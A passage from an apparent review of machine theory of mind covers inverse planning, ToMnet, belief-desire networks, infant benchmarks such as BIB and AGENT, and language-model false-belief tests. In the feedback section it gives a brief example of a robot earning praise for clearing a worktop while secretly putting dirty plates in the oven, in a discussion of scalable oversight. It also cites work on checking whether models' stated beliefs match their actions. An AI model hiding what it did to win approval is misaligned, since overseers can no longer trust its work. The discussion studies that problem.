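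*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) applies the same idea to experiments in which people guess which of two cages some balls came from. It assumes that the reward for a correct guess is known and estimates each person's beliefs from their guesses. If someone always names the cage she thinks is more likely, her guesses show only which cage that is. If she is less consistent when she is less sure, how often she picks each cage also shows roughly how confident she is.

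Knowing someone's goal may not be enough to predict what they will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved this for AI systems, though the mathematics applies to any agent that acts on a model of cause and effect. In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments. The observer knows the AI's goal and assumes that it correctly predicts the effects of both treatments on its usual patients. The AI then meets patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Its past behaviour is consistent with believing that one treatment is up to 0.8 better than the other, or up to 0.4 worse, on a scale where outcomes run from 0 to 1. The observer therefore cannot tell which treatment it will choose. Watching it in more environments narrows the range, but past behaviour rules out nothing if the observer knows only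 that something has changed, and not how.

Doering and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating pedestrians whose beliefs and desires they set. They train their neural network on these known beliefs and desires, and do not claim that it could have inferred them from behaviour alone. Records of real people do not include this information. A system trained on such records might learn to recognise habits that merely accompany a belief instead of the belief itself, and the difference would be hard to detect.

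### Watching the eyes and asking questions

Where Ana looks would give the robot useful evidence. If she looks straight at the rack as she comes in, she has probably seen the mug. But the robot can't tell from her gaze alone what she concluded from what she saw, and she might have been looking for a plate.

Asking Ana "Do you want your mug?" would usually be better still. In everyday life this works because the robot assumes that she understands the question, knows what she wants and answers honestly. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, answers are just more behaviour. The perverse Ana, who hates tea and always acts against her own wishes, would say "yes, please". The Alice who wants to flatter Bob has a good reason to say she is playing for the money.

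Researchers can check some stated beliefs against actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a test for the beliefs that language models state, and the same reasoning applies to people. Suppose that on many different days Ana says there is a 50 per cent chance that her mug is in the cupboard. If she goes to the cupboard more often on the days when the mug really is there, she must be acting on something she did not report. This is true no matter what she wants, provided the situation affects her choices only through her beliefs. But the test cannot catch every false report. If Ana says 80 per cent whenever she believes the chance is 60 per cent, she will pass, because she still gives different answers when her beliefs differ.

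Feedback has a related weakness, because people judge what they think happened. Ana may praise a robot for clearing the worktop without knowing that it put the dirty plates in the oven. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) examines how much such feedback reveals about a person's goals if the machine has a model of how that person forms beliefs from what they see. The machine can then rule out goals that do not fit the feedback, but several may remain. It also needs a way to obtain that model.

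### What people take for granted about each other

People face the same ambiguity as machines, yet they constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could have learned them from observation alone. A machine could adopt these assumptions from people. AutoToM probably draws on assumptions in human writing when it uses a language model to propose plausible goals and beliefs.

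This is the most practical reply, and it is probably enough in a kitchen, but it is less reliable where people disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A machine that borrows its assumptions from some people may misread others who don't share them.

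Shared assumptions also fail when the right goal is not among those the observer considers. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, imagines an observer who has never heard of mail and sees someone post a letter. None of the goals the observer knows is the right one. Uchiyama suggests that people treat such a failure as a clue that the world works in some way they have not yet discovered, and explore to find out how. No experiments yet support this idea.

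## Can a neural network learn to model people by watching agents act?

An inverse planner works only if someone first specifies how people turn beliefs and desires into actions. A neural network can instead learn this by watching many agents and learning to predict what they will do next. In small simulated worlds, networks have learned to predict the actions of agents with false beliefs. It is less clear whether they do this by representing those beliefs, and the network with the most explicit record of beliefs was given the agents' actual beliefs during training.

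### ToMnet

The usual starting point is ToMnet, a system from the DeepMind laboratory that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) present in *Machine Theory of Mind*. It has three parts:

- The character network reads what an agent did in earlier episodes and condenses it into a short list of numbers.
- The mental-state network does the same for what the agent has done so far in the current episode.
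- The prediction network combines both summaries with the present scene. It estimates the agent's next step, which object the agent will end up taking, and where the agent will spend its time.

The numbers in ToMnet's summaries have no preset meaning. The network trains on many different agents and adjusts the summaries to improve its predictions. It learns a prior for what agents are like in general and how to update that prior after a few observations of a new agent. For very simple agents that moved at random, each favouring certain directions, its estimates came close to those that Bayes' rule gives.

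The agents moved around mazes of 11 by 11 squares, with walls and four coloured objects. In one experiment, each agent saw the whole maze, planned perfectly and had a favourite object. The researchers then heavily penalised a fifth of the agents for each step, so those agents tended to take whatever was nearest. When ToMnet was shown an agent going a long way for an object, it predicted that the agent would seek that object again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take a nearby one again. The naive utility calculus also infers desire from effort, but ToMnet learned to do so from examples.

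Later experiments used agents that were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some saw only the five-by-five square around them and had no memory, and some had the same limited view but had a memory. ToMnet learned to distinguish these types by their behaviour, without labels. It also split the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about. Both groups explored the maze by following the walls, but in opposite directions.

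### False beliefs in a maze

To create false beliefs, the researchers made agents reach a star before going for their favourite object. One time in ten, the four objects swapped places when the agent reached the star. Agents that saw the swap often changed course, while those that could not see it carried on as if nothing had moved. ToMnet saw the whole maze, including every swap.

In a maze version of the Sally-Anne test, the researchers led agents past their favourite object to a star and varied how far away the star was. ToMnet correctly predicted that an agent would be much less likely to turn back if it could see the objects swap places, and that a swap out of view would make little difference. The pattern was similar but less sharp in randomly generated mazes, because ToMnet overestimated how much distant swaps would affect agents. It made much the same predictions even when its training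 included no swaps.

ToMnet therefore cannot simply have memorised how agents react to swaps. But in these mazes, distant objects are also out of sight, so a network could do well by learning that distant objects hardly affect an agent's next step, without learning anything about what the agent believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues partly address this. When they trained ToMnet on agents with views of different sizes, it inferred how far each agent could see from that agent's past behaviour and adjusted its predictions. So it was not using one fixed distance for all agents, though it might have learned a separate distance for each kind of agent.

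ToMnet's first version could not state what an agent believed. Rabinowitz and colleagues added this ability by training the agents to report where they believed each object was, then training ToMnet to predict those reports from the agents' behaviour. ToMnet correctly predicted more false reports from agents that saw less. They warn that this method probably won't scale, because it needs access to other agents' beliefs during training and nobody can predict beliefs about everything.

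ToMnet's prediction of the agent's next step also did not depend on the belief it predicted, so researchers could not change the predicted belief and see what the agent would then do. Later versions kept the same three-part design, according to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023). One of them, ToMnet-G, first appeared as a baseline in the paper that introduced the AGENT benchmark.

### Separate outputs for belief and desire

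In November 2026, Doering and colleagues published Structured Machine Theory of Mind, a framework that predicts actions from explicit beliefs and desires. Its simulated pedestrians walk between 24 places in six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that some places are closed, though all are open. For each trip, the pedestrian picks a category, then a place in it that she believes is open, and takes nearly the shortest route.

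The network's input is ten of a walker's earlier trips, five recent trips, and the current route so far. It uses the earlier and recent trips to estimate how much the walker favours each of the 24 places (the desire output) and the probability that she thinks each place is open (the belief output). If she used to visit a café often but has stopped, for example, she may think it has closed. A goal predictor then estimates where she is going from the current route and these two outputs, with no other information about her past trips.

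During training, the researchers corrected the network's outputs against every walker's true preferences and beliefs, so it did not learn about mental states from behaviour alone, which would have been much harder. At test time, its only input was the trips.

The table gives the percentage of trips for which each method's first guess at the destination was right. A random guess would be right about 4 per cent of the time.

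| Method | Familiar walkers, half the route | New walkers, half the route | New walkers, 90% of the route | New walkers with new combinations of false beliefs, half the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-visited place | 12.3 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 14.2 |
| Network that sees only the current route | 28.0 | 26.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| Network that also sees past trips | 31.5 | 28.8 | 45.2 | 28.3 |
| The same, also trained to output beliefs and desires | 31.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 28.8 |
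| Structured network | 36.3 | 36.1 | 60.4 | 38.0 |
| Inverse planner | 34.8 | 40.4 | 71.3 | 39.8 |

The inverse planner has an advantage because the researchers built in the fact that walkers take nearly the shortest route. Given the whole route, it is right 93.1 per cent of the time for familiar walkers, compared with 55.6 per cent for the structured network.

The most informative comparison is with the network that was also trained to output beliefs and desires. It had the same corrections in training and saw the same trips, but its goal predictor could use anything it had picked up from past trips. In the table, the structured network beats it by 5 to 14 points. This lead did not hold up in further runs, when the researchers trained both networks from five random starting points. There, the unrestricted network was right 25.3 per cent of the time for familiar walkers, against 19.6 per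 cent for the structured network. When the researchers made false beliefs more common, the two were about equal. Routing predictions through beliefs and desires therefore does not reliably make them more accurate. Doering and colleagues claim only that the structured network predicts competitively and lets a user edit a belief or a desire.

### What happens when researchers change a belief or a desire

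Changing a desire worked well. For example, when the researchers took a walker halfway along her route and replaced her desire output with that of someone who wanted food, the predicted probability that she was going to one of the four food places rose. Across all categories, the average rise for familiar walkers was about 34 percentage points when the replacement profile was written by hand, and about 15 when it was averaged from the network's own outputs. Results were similar for new walkers.

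Changing a belief had a much smaller effect. The researchers chose trips to one of a walker's three favourite places, marked the destination as closed in the belief output, and marked the other three places in its category as open. The destination's predicted probability fell by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because nobody in this simulation sets out for a place she believes is closed. When they counted each walker once instead of every trip separately, the drop was no longer statistically significant for familiar walkers (p = 0.052), but it was for new ones.

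They also ran the simulator to see where a walker with the changed belief or desire would go. The network's top prediction matched the simulator's result in 6 to 9 per cent of cases after a change of belief, and in 9 to 22 per cent after a change of desire. In the main version of the simulation, where false beliefs are rare, marking the destination as closed even made the network very slightly more likely to predict it in this check.

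Beliefs added little to the network's goal predictions. When the researchers removed the belief output and retrained the network, its accuracy changed by less than one point, whereas removing desires lowered it substantially. A walker believes that at most five of the 24 places are closed, so her beliefs seldom change where she goes.

The belief output was not very accurate either. It was right about 76 per cent of the time on whether a walker thought a place was open, but always answering "open" would have been right about 85 per cent of the time. F1 is a fairer measure because it is high only if the network finds most of the places a walker thinks are closed and raises few false alarms. The network's F1 was about 0.39 out of 1. It rose to 0.52 when the researchers made false beliefs more common, and they suggest that the original problem was mostly a shortage of examples. But F1 tends to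 rise anyway when walkers think more places are closed. Calling every place closed would score about 0.24 in the first setting and 0.46 in the second, so the network's lead over that strategy shrank.

### Adding minds to world models

A world model is a system that predicts how a scene will unfold, often based on what someone in it does. Most world models track objects and movement. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) proposed adding a "mental world model", a representation of people's mental states, including their emotions and their beliefs about the physical world and each other. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the physical and mental models would work together. The physical model would record where a cup is, and the mental model would record where the user thinks it is and update this as the user sees or hears new things.

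Fei and Zhao (2026), in *Mental World Modeling*, use a case much like Ana's, in which someone moves a woman's mug while she looks away. They give a short proof that a model of the physical scene alone is not enough. Let s be the physical scene, m and m′ two possible states of mind, and a an action. Suppose that

P(a | s, m) ≠ P(a | s, m′)

If s is a snapshot of the kitchen, a model given only s must make the same prediction in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. But a network given the whole day's observations also has the information that Ana was out when the mug moved. It could learn to predict the cupboard directly from that history, without keeping a separate record of her beliefs.

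The MENTIS system prompts an existing language model through a series of steps instead of learning from watching agents. The model first describes the physical scene and everyone's mental states, then works out what one person can see and know. For each of six possible actions, it predicts the physical outcome and how people's mental states would change. It scores these predicted futures for physical plausibility, fit with the person's beliefs and goals, and social appropriateness, and a fixed rule picks the best one.

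Fei and Zhao tested this method with eight OpenAI and Anthropic models on 448 scenes in text, images or video. The models had to choose what a person would most probably do next. The scores below are F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the eight models.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Sees only the six options, not the scene | 31.3 |
| Answers directly | 63.3 |
| Reasons step by step | 74.6 |
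| Reasons six times and takes a vote | 77.9 |
| Describes the scene and mental states, but predicts no futures | 82.6 |
| Full method without mental states | 75.8 |
| Full method without the physical scene | 71.4 |
| Full method | 87.9 |
| People | 98.5 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, the full method scored 26.4 points higher than direct answers in scenes about relations between people and 14.0 points higher in scenes about objects. The method's main weakness was predicting what would happen next. Giving this model the correct next states raised its score from 90.7 to 94.2, a larger gain than from correcting any other step.

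Fei and Zhao's results show that explicit mental states help predict human decisions, but they don't support the paper's conclusion that such states are necessary. Without mental states, the full method did slightly worse than asking the same models six times and taking a vote. Those models were free to consider what people believed, and may well have done so without writing it down in a fixed format. The test also doesn't show whether a network could learn to model mental states by observation, because the language models had already learned about people from human writing. The same is true of the text-based system that Wang and Tong also call a mental world model.

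### Beliefs or surface regularities?

The main objection to all these systems is that a network can predict behaviour from regularities without representing what anyone believes. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests language models as world models of simulated societies, gives this objection some support. GLM-5.3 was the best at forecasting quantities but scored below chance at inferring traits. Both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse than Sol at inferring beliefs and at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that a model understands agents' mental states.

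Editing a belief is a better test, because it shows whether the prediction depends on the belief output. But it doesn't show that this output measures belief. In the pedestrian simulation, preferences never change, so if a walker stops going to her favourite gym, the most likely explanation is that she thinks it is closed. The network could score well by treating "has not been there lately" as "believes it is closed". Real people also lose interest in exercise, so a harder simulation could include walkers who do, and check whether the network distinguishes them from walkers who think the gym is closed. Their movements would provide the evidence, since someone who still wants to exercise will go to another gym.

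ToMnet needs a test that separates distance from sight. If walls blocked the agents' view, some swaps would be close but hidden, and others far away but visible down a long corridor. A network that relies on distance would mispredict the agents' behavior in both cases. Researchers could also look for the numbers in ToMnet's summaries that correspond to an agent's belief and change them. If those numbers do represent the belief, the predicted next step and the predicted final object should both change to match the new belief.

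Neither ToMnet nor the pedestrian network learned from real people, and no dataset records real people's beliefs. Doering and colleagues suggest using public disruptions with known announcement times. If a station closes at noon and the operator announces it at one, people who set out in between will still head for the station. A network that tracks belief should predict this, and should also predict that they will change their routes only after they hear the news.

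## How do machines compare with infants on the same tests?

Researchers have shown infants and neural networks the same videos of plain shapes moving around a screen. In the main comparison, published in 2023, eleven-month-olds passed two of six tests, and three networks modelled on ToMnet passed only one of those two. That same year, another kind of network passed both of the tests that the infants had passed. In 2022, a system based on inverse planning got nearly everything right, including the tests that the infants failed, but its makers had built in much of the knowledge it needed.

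### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts well-known infant experiments to test machines too. The observer looks down on a grid where an agent, a coloured shape with no eyes or limbs, moves among objects and walls. The agent behaves consistently in eight familiarisation clips, and then a test clip ends in one of two ways.

| Task | Familiarisation clips | Less surprising ending | More surprising ending |
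|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | The agent always goes to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place | The objects have swapped places, and the agent goes to its usual object | The agent goes to the usual place, and so to the other object |
| New agent | The agent always goes to the same one of two objects, wherever it is | A new agent goes to the other object | The original agent goes to the other object |
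| Blocked object | As for the new agent | Walls enclose the usual object, and the agent goes to the other one | Both objects are within reach, and the agent goes to the other one |
| Efficient agent | The agent takes a short path round a barrier to an object | The barrier has gone or changed, and the agent takes a new short path | The agent takes a needlessly long path |
| Inefficient agent | One agent goes round a barrier, and another makes the same detour with nothing in its way | The agent that made needless detours takes a long path | The agent that had been efficient takes a long path |
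| Key and lock | The agent uses a key to remove a barrier around an object, then goes to the object | The barrier is no longer in the way, and the agent goes straight to the object | The agent goes to the key anyway |

In one version of the key task, the barrier still encloses the object in some test clips, and in those clips the observer should expect the agent to go to the key. As in the original infant experiments, the more surprising ending usually looks more like the earlier clips, so an observer that responds only to appearance should get the answer wrong.

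Models predict the test clip step by step, with some predicting the next image and others the agent's next move. The benchmark counts a model's largest error during the clip as its surprise. The model gets a pair of clips right if this error is larger for the more surprising ending, so 0.41 against 0.40 earns the same credit as 0.6 against 0.4. A model that guessed would get half the pairs right.

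Before the test, a machine can learn from 28,000 practice episodes, which cover four simpler tasks and contain no surprising endings. In one task, the agent walks to a single object. In another, it chooses between two objects right beside it. To pass the preferred-object test, a network has to combine what it learned from these two tasks.

Gandhi's team trained three networks, two that predicted the agent's next move and one that predicted the next image. All three predicted efficient paths, and got at least 93 per cent of the test pairs on efficiency right. On the preferred-object task, two scored 48 per cent because they usually predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object. The third scored 26 per cent, well below chance, because it had learned to predict that the agent would go to a particular place. The practice episodes contained evidence against both predictions.

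### Eleven-month-olds take the same test

Stojnić and colleagues showed the six tasks to 58 eleven-month-olds over Zoom. Parents kept their eyes closed, and the experimenter timed how long the infants looked without knowing which ending was on the screen. The team registered its design and analysis in advance and stopped recruiting once 32 infants had completed all six tasks. Each task had data from 47 to 49 infants.

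Infants looked longer at the more surprising ending in the preferred-object task (p = 0.049) and the efficient-agent task (p = 0.008), but showed no reliable difference in the other four. Across all six tasks combined, their tendency to look longer at the more surprising ending was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

These failures do not show that infants lack the abilities being tested, since infants had passed similar tests in earlier experiments. In the new-agent task, they looked slightly longer at the ending that should have been *less* surprising, perhaps because the new agent appeared only in that ending. In the blocked-object task, the walls changed between the familiarisation and test clips, so infants may have thought the agent was now somewhere else. The key may also have puzzled them, since the infants who recognised an action as a means to an end in earlier experiments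 did so when the tool was familiar, such as a cloth with a toy on it, or when they had tried the tool themselves.

In the inefficient-agent task, infants saw a different comparison from the one in the benchmark. An agent that had earlier made needless detours now took either a short path or a long one, and infants did not look reliably longer at either (p = 0.12). Stojnić and colleagues still conclude that infants expect even this agent to become efficient in a new setting, because the result did not differ reliably from the result for the efficient agent. This is weak support, since with samples of this size the two results could easily fail to differ even if infants had no expectation about the inefficient agent.

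The team then trained the three kinds of network on the practice episodes, five times each, and tested them on the infants' videos. None predicted that the agent would go to its usual object. All of them predicted efficient paths, more strongly than the infants had expected them. On the tasks where the infants had shown no expectation, the networks did little better. For instance, they seemed to succeed with the key, but only in clips with no barrier and not in clips where the barrier was present but out of the way, so they had not learned what the key was for.

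In an unplanned analysis, the researchers also measured how far each network's pattern of surprise across the six tasks was from the infants'. The distances were 0.30, 0.32 and 0.49. A hypothetical model that found both endings equally surprising in every task was closer to the infants than any of the networks, at 0.14, partly because the infants' own preferences were small. On this measure, a machine that learned to expect what adults expect could also look less like an infant.

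### Testing machines on unfamiliar situations

A second benchmark, published the same year, concentrates on whether a model can apply what it has learned to new situations. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, used three-dimensional animations in which a ball, cone or cube moves around walls, ramps, gaps and bridges. AGENT has four scenarios:

- **Goal preferences.** An agent that has chosen one of two objects should choose it again, even if it is now somewhere else or harder to reach.
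- **Action efficiency.** An agent that jumped over a wall should stop jumping when the wall has gone.
- **Unobserved constraints.** An agent makes a detour behind a screen. When the screen falls, there should be an obstacle that made the detour necessary.
- **Cost and reward.** An agent will clear a higher obstacle for one object than for another. When it can choose between them, it should take the one it worked harder for.

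Shu and colleagues compared machines with adults, not infants. Three hundred people rated how surprising the test clips were. An individual's ratings put 91 per cent of pairs in the right order, and the group's average ratings got every pair right.

The team tested two models. BIPaCK (Bayesian Inverse Planning and Core Knowledge) rebuilds the scene in a physics simulator. It estimates from the familiarisation clips how much the agent values each object and how strongly it avoids effort, then uses these estimates to plan a path for the agent. The further the actual path is from the planned one, the more surprising BIPaCK rates the clip. The other model, ToMnet-G, is a version of ToMnet that learns from training clips to predict paths and has no planner. For the main results, both models received the exact position, size and colour of everything in the scene, so neither had to recognise anything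 in an image.

The researchers trained the models on every kind of trial, then repeated the test with some kinds left out of training. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model put in the right order.

| Training | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of trial | 86 | 96 |
| One kind of trial left out of a scenario | 63 | 94 |
| One whole scenario left out | 74 | 94 |

Even with full training, ToMnet-G seems to have relied on a shortcut in the goal-preference scenario, namely that agents avoid difficult obstacles. It was right every time when the less-liked object was also harder to reach. When the two objects were equally hard to reach, so that only the agent's preference could predict its choice, ToMnet-G was right 73 per cent of the time in one version and 53 per cent in another.

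In one kind of trial, the surprising clip shows the agent moving through a solid wall. When ToMnet-G had not trained on such trials, it got only 5 per cent of these pairs right, which means it almost always rated moving through the wall as the less surprising event. Its score on cost and reward also fell to 35 per cent when one kind of trial was missing from its training. BIPaCK's largest losses came from misjudging effort. For example, it sometimes expected an agent to go round a low wall that the agent jumped over.

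### How the scores have changed

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applies inverse planning to BIB. For each agent, the model estimates how likely the agent is to choose each object and how efficient it is. It starts as if the agent had already chosen each object once. After the agent makes eight trips to a blue object and none to a red one, the model assigns a probability of 9/10 to it choosing blue again. For a new agent, that probability starts at 1/2, so a trip to the red object is less surprising from the new agent than from the first.

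The efficiency estimate is the β of noisy rationality. If an agent keeps taking detours when nothing is in its way, the estimate falls, and the next detour is less surprising. When walls enclose an object, the model rules that object out as a goal and divides its probability among the remaining possible goals. The model judges a test clip by how much its estimates of the agent's goal and efficiency changed during the clip, and by how improbable the agent's movements were. It scored between 96.0 and 99.7 per cent on each of the benchmark's five sets of tasks.

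Neural networks have improved more slowly. Hein and Diepold (*Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, 2023) tested a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier images matter for predicting the next one. It used the same practice episodes as the 2021 networks, received only images, and scored 81 per cent on the preferred-object task, where no earlier network had done better than chance.

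Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2023), in *Neural Reasoning About Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, gave their network more help by supplying a graph that lists every agent and object, with its type, colour, shape and position, and records how they are arranged. Li, Yasuda and colleagues (2024), in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention*, went back to images alone and trained a transformer on BIB's practice tasks and twelve new ones.

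The table gives each model's percentage of correct pairs. The figures for the efficient agent are averages over two versions of the task, and those for the key are averages over three.

| Task | Infants (2023) | ToMnet-style networks (2021) | Bayesian model (2022) | Video transformer (2023) | Graph network (2023) | Li and colleagues' transformer (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred object | Passed | 26.3–48.3 | 99.7 | 80.8 | 48.5 | 73.7 |
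| New agent | No reliable difference | 48.2–50.3 | 99.2 | 49.2 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| Blocked object | No reliable difference | 74.0–81.6 | 99.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| Efficient agent | Passed | 95.3–99.5 | 95.8 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Inefficient agent | No reliable difference | 50.1–73.8 | 96.6 | 34.1 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Key and lock | No reliable difference | 67.0–79.9 | 98.5 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

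Only the preferred-object and efficient-agent rows compare machines with something infants demonstrably did. In both, the video transformer and the 2024 transformer give the infants' answer well above chance. The other four rows measure how well machines match the researchers' view of what is surprising. Adults would probably share that view, but these infants did not show it.

The graph network scored 74.9 per cent on the new-agent task, so Bortoletto and colleagues credit it with tying preferences to particular agents. Oddly, it performed at chance on the preferred-object task, which tests whether an agent prefers an object at all. This may be because the usual object stays in the same place in the preferred-object clips but moves around in the new-agent clips, so only the new-agent clips let an observer distinguish a preference for the object from a preference for its location.

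### Tests of belief and newer models

None of BIB's six tasks requires an observer to track beliefs, since the agent can see the whole grid. Gandhi and colleagues suggested false belief as a natural extension, and Li and colleagues built tasks to test it. An agent learns that an object is in one of two rooms, and a second agent later moves it to the other room. The first agent watches the move in the true-belief task but is away during it in the false-belief task.

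The transformer was right on 97.5 per cent of true-belief pairs and 2.4 per cent of false-belief pairs. It almost always predicted that the agent would go to where the object really was. The robot in Ana's kitchen makes the same mistake when it has no record of her beliefs. Li and colleagues point out that the network may instead have failed to learn that a screen blocks an agent's view, in which case it lacked the information needed to infer a false belief.

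Their benchmark also includes social tasks. The transformer was about 60 per cent accurate at predicting that an agent would approach another that had helped it or avoid one that had hindered it. The evidence from infants is weaker for these tasks than for BIB's main ones. Li and colleagues cite infants' preference for helpers, which the ManyBabies consortium did not find, and Onishi and Baillargeon's false-belief experiment, whose interpretation is still disputed.

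All the network scores in the table come from small models that learned only from animated shapes. The video transformer had about 770,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The scores date from 2021 to 2024 and are a poor guide to what the largest models can do now.

In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (August 2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues gave nine leading vision-language models an adult test with similar animations, the Frith-Happé triangles. In some films the triangles move at random, in some they pursue simple goals, and in others one triangle seems to coax or trick another. The models' answers were close to those of typical adults for the random and goal-directed films, but they attributed too little intention to the triangles in the films about mental states.

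The best models are therefore no longer obviously weak at attributing simple goals to moving shapes, although describing a film is different from predicting what an agent will do next. The same nine models did badly on a perspective test in which a person asks for an object but cannot see everything the model can see. Without reasoning first, the models answered from their own viewpoint instead of the person's on 78 per cent of trials. Reasoning first helped several of them considerably.

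### What does a pass show?

The infants in Stojnić's experiment saw eight clips per task and had no practice with this grid world, but they had eleven months of experience with people and objects, which no network had. The networks had thousands of practice episodes, and some also received an exact list of what was in each scene.

The Bayesian model for BIB had no need to learn from the practice episodes because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied most of what it needed:

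- a file that identified every agent, object and wall and gave its position
- the rules of the grid, including what keys and locks do
- a planner that finds the cheapest route
- the assumption that agents want objects and tend to be efficient.

They also tuned the Bayesian model's plausibility ratings on 220 episodes they had made to resemble the test, some with implausible endings, whereas the networks never saw an implausible ending before the test. Bortoletto and colleagues declined to compare their network with the Bayesian model for these reasons. The scene file may matter least, because a version of the model that worked out the scene from three-dimensional images did about as well on DARPA's version of the test.

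The Bayesian model's score shows for the first time that a few assumptions about goals and effort are enough to produce the intended answers in all the tasks. It does not show that a machine can discover those assumptions, or that infants use them. The model also does the new-agent and key tasks easily, unlike eleven-month-olds, so it is not a close description of how they reason.

A network can give the right answer for the wrong reason, so its passes need a different check. Hein and Diepold looked at the images their video transformer predicted. In the key task, it got most pairs right without learning what the key does. It usually predicted that the key would disappear at the first step, before the agent had reached it. In practice episodes the key was always right beside the agent, so it did disappear almost at once. The network also often predicted that the barrier would vanish near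 the end of the clip, even if nobody had used the key.

The network's success on the preferred-object task looks more genuine. When the researchers hid parts of the familiarisation clips from it, its prediction depended most on the agent's first or last steps. The last steps show which object the agent reached, which is evidence of its preference. In the new-agent task, though, the network redrew the familiar agent in place of the new one in 28 per cent of the clips where the new one appeared, so it is unlikely to predict different behaviour for the two agents.

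### Build the knowledge in, or learn it?

The best evidence for building knowledge about agents into models is that such models handle new situations well. When Shu and colleagues left one kind of trial out of the training, BIPaCK's score fell by two points and ToMnet-G's fell by 23. BIPaCK can compute what a sensible agent would do at an unfamiliar obstacle, while ToMnet-G depends on the obstacle resembling one it has seen. The Bayesian model for BIB learns an agent's preference from eight clips, as infants do.

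The same approach reproduces other infant findings. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) describes a model that, like the ten-month-olds in the wall-jumping experiment, predicts that a character will choose the target it worked harder for. The approach also fits evidence that infants expect efficient action by three months, which leaves them little time to learn this from examples.

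The main objection is that the tests suit these models unusually well. The clips' programmers gave the agents preferences for objects and mostly made them take sensible routes, and the Bayesian models assume the same. Li and colleagues warn that such models may do poorly in real scenes that the modelers did not anticipate. BIPaCK assumes that every goal is an object, so it could not represent someone who crosses the kitchen to stand in the sun. Adding other kinds of goals takes more engineering, and *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* notes that many existing models of this kind already have thousands of lines of code.

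Those who think this kind of reasoning can be learned can reply that no network has had a fair chance on these tests. An infant sees people reach, fail, try again and use things, and from a few months old can experiment for itself. The networks only watched shapes on a grid, and their mistakes often come from chance patterns in the training episodes. For example, the video transformer learned that the key vanishes at the first step, which it could not have done if the key had sometimes been far from the agent in training. A better architecture, trained on the same episodes, raised the best network score on the preferred-object task from 48 to 81 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest training on recordings from cameras worn by infants, or letting a simulated agent act for itself.

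More data will not help if it contains the same coincidences. Li and colleagues' transformer trained on three times as many kinds of practice task as the video transformer, plus BIB's own four, but scored only 21 per cent when the barrier blocked the object. It had apparently learned that the barrier fades after a certain time. In the test the agent had further to walk, so the barrier was still there when the network predicted it would be gone.

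On present evidence, built-in structure is clearly better when the world is small and the training is narrow. None of these networks had anything like an infant's first year of experience, so it is unknown how well a network would do after it. Hein and Diepold see value in testing networks that include methods such as the Bayesian model, and Li and colleagues hope for new approaches that combine the strengths of both. BIPaCK can already take its scene from a separate vision system, but it was given exact positions when it earned the scores that made it look better than people.

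## Do language models attribute mental states to people?

Recent language models usually answer correctly when asked what a character in a story knows or believes. They are less reliable at using that answer to predict what the character will do or to choose their own next move, although the strongest models now match or beat people in some text-based games. Researchers disagree about whether correct answers show that a model attributes beliefs to anyone.

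Language models learn by predicting text, much of which describes people who are mistaken about something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that false-belief tests and their answers are common online, so most models have probably encountered them in training. A model that answers "the basket" when asked where Sally will look may only be repeating its training text.

### The bag of popcorn

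*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested several models on 40 false-belief tasks. A research assistant wrote new stories for the tasks so that the models could not have seen them before. The May 2020 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved about 40 per cent of the tasks, the January 2022 version solved 70 per cent, and the November 2022 version, known as GPT-3.5, solved 90 per cent.

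In one task, a bag full of popcorn has a label that reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it, reads the label. The model has to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The right answer is "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 gave it a probability of 99 per cent.

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to this story. After each change, Sam should expect popcorn, or at least have no reason to expect chocolate.

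| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to Sam believing the bag holds chocolate |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is made of transparent plastic | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

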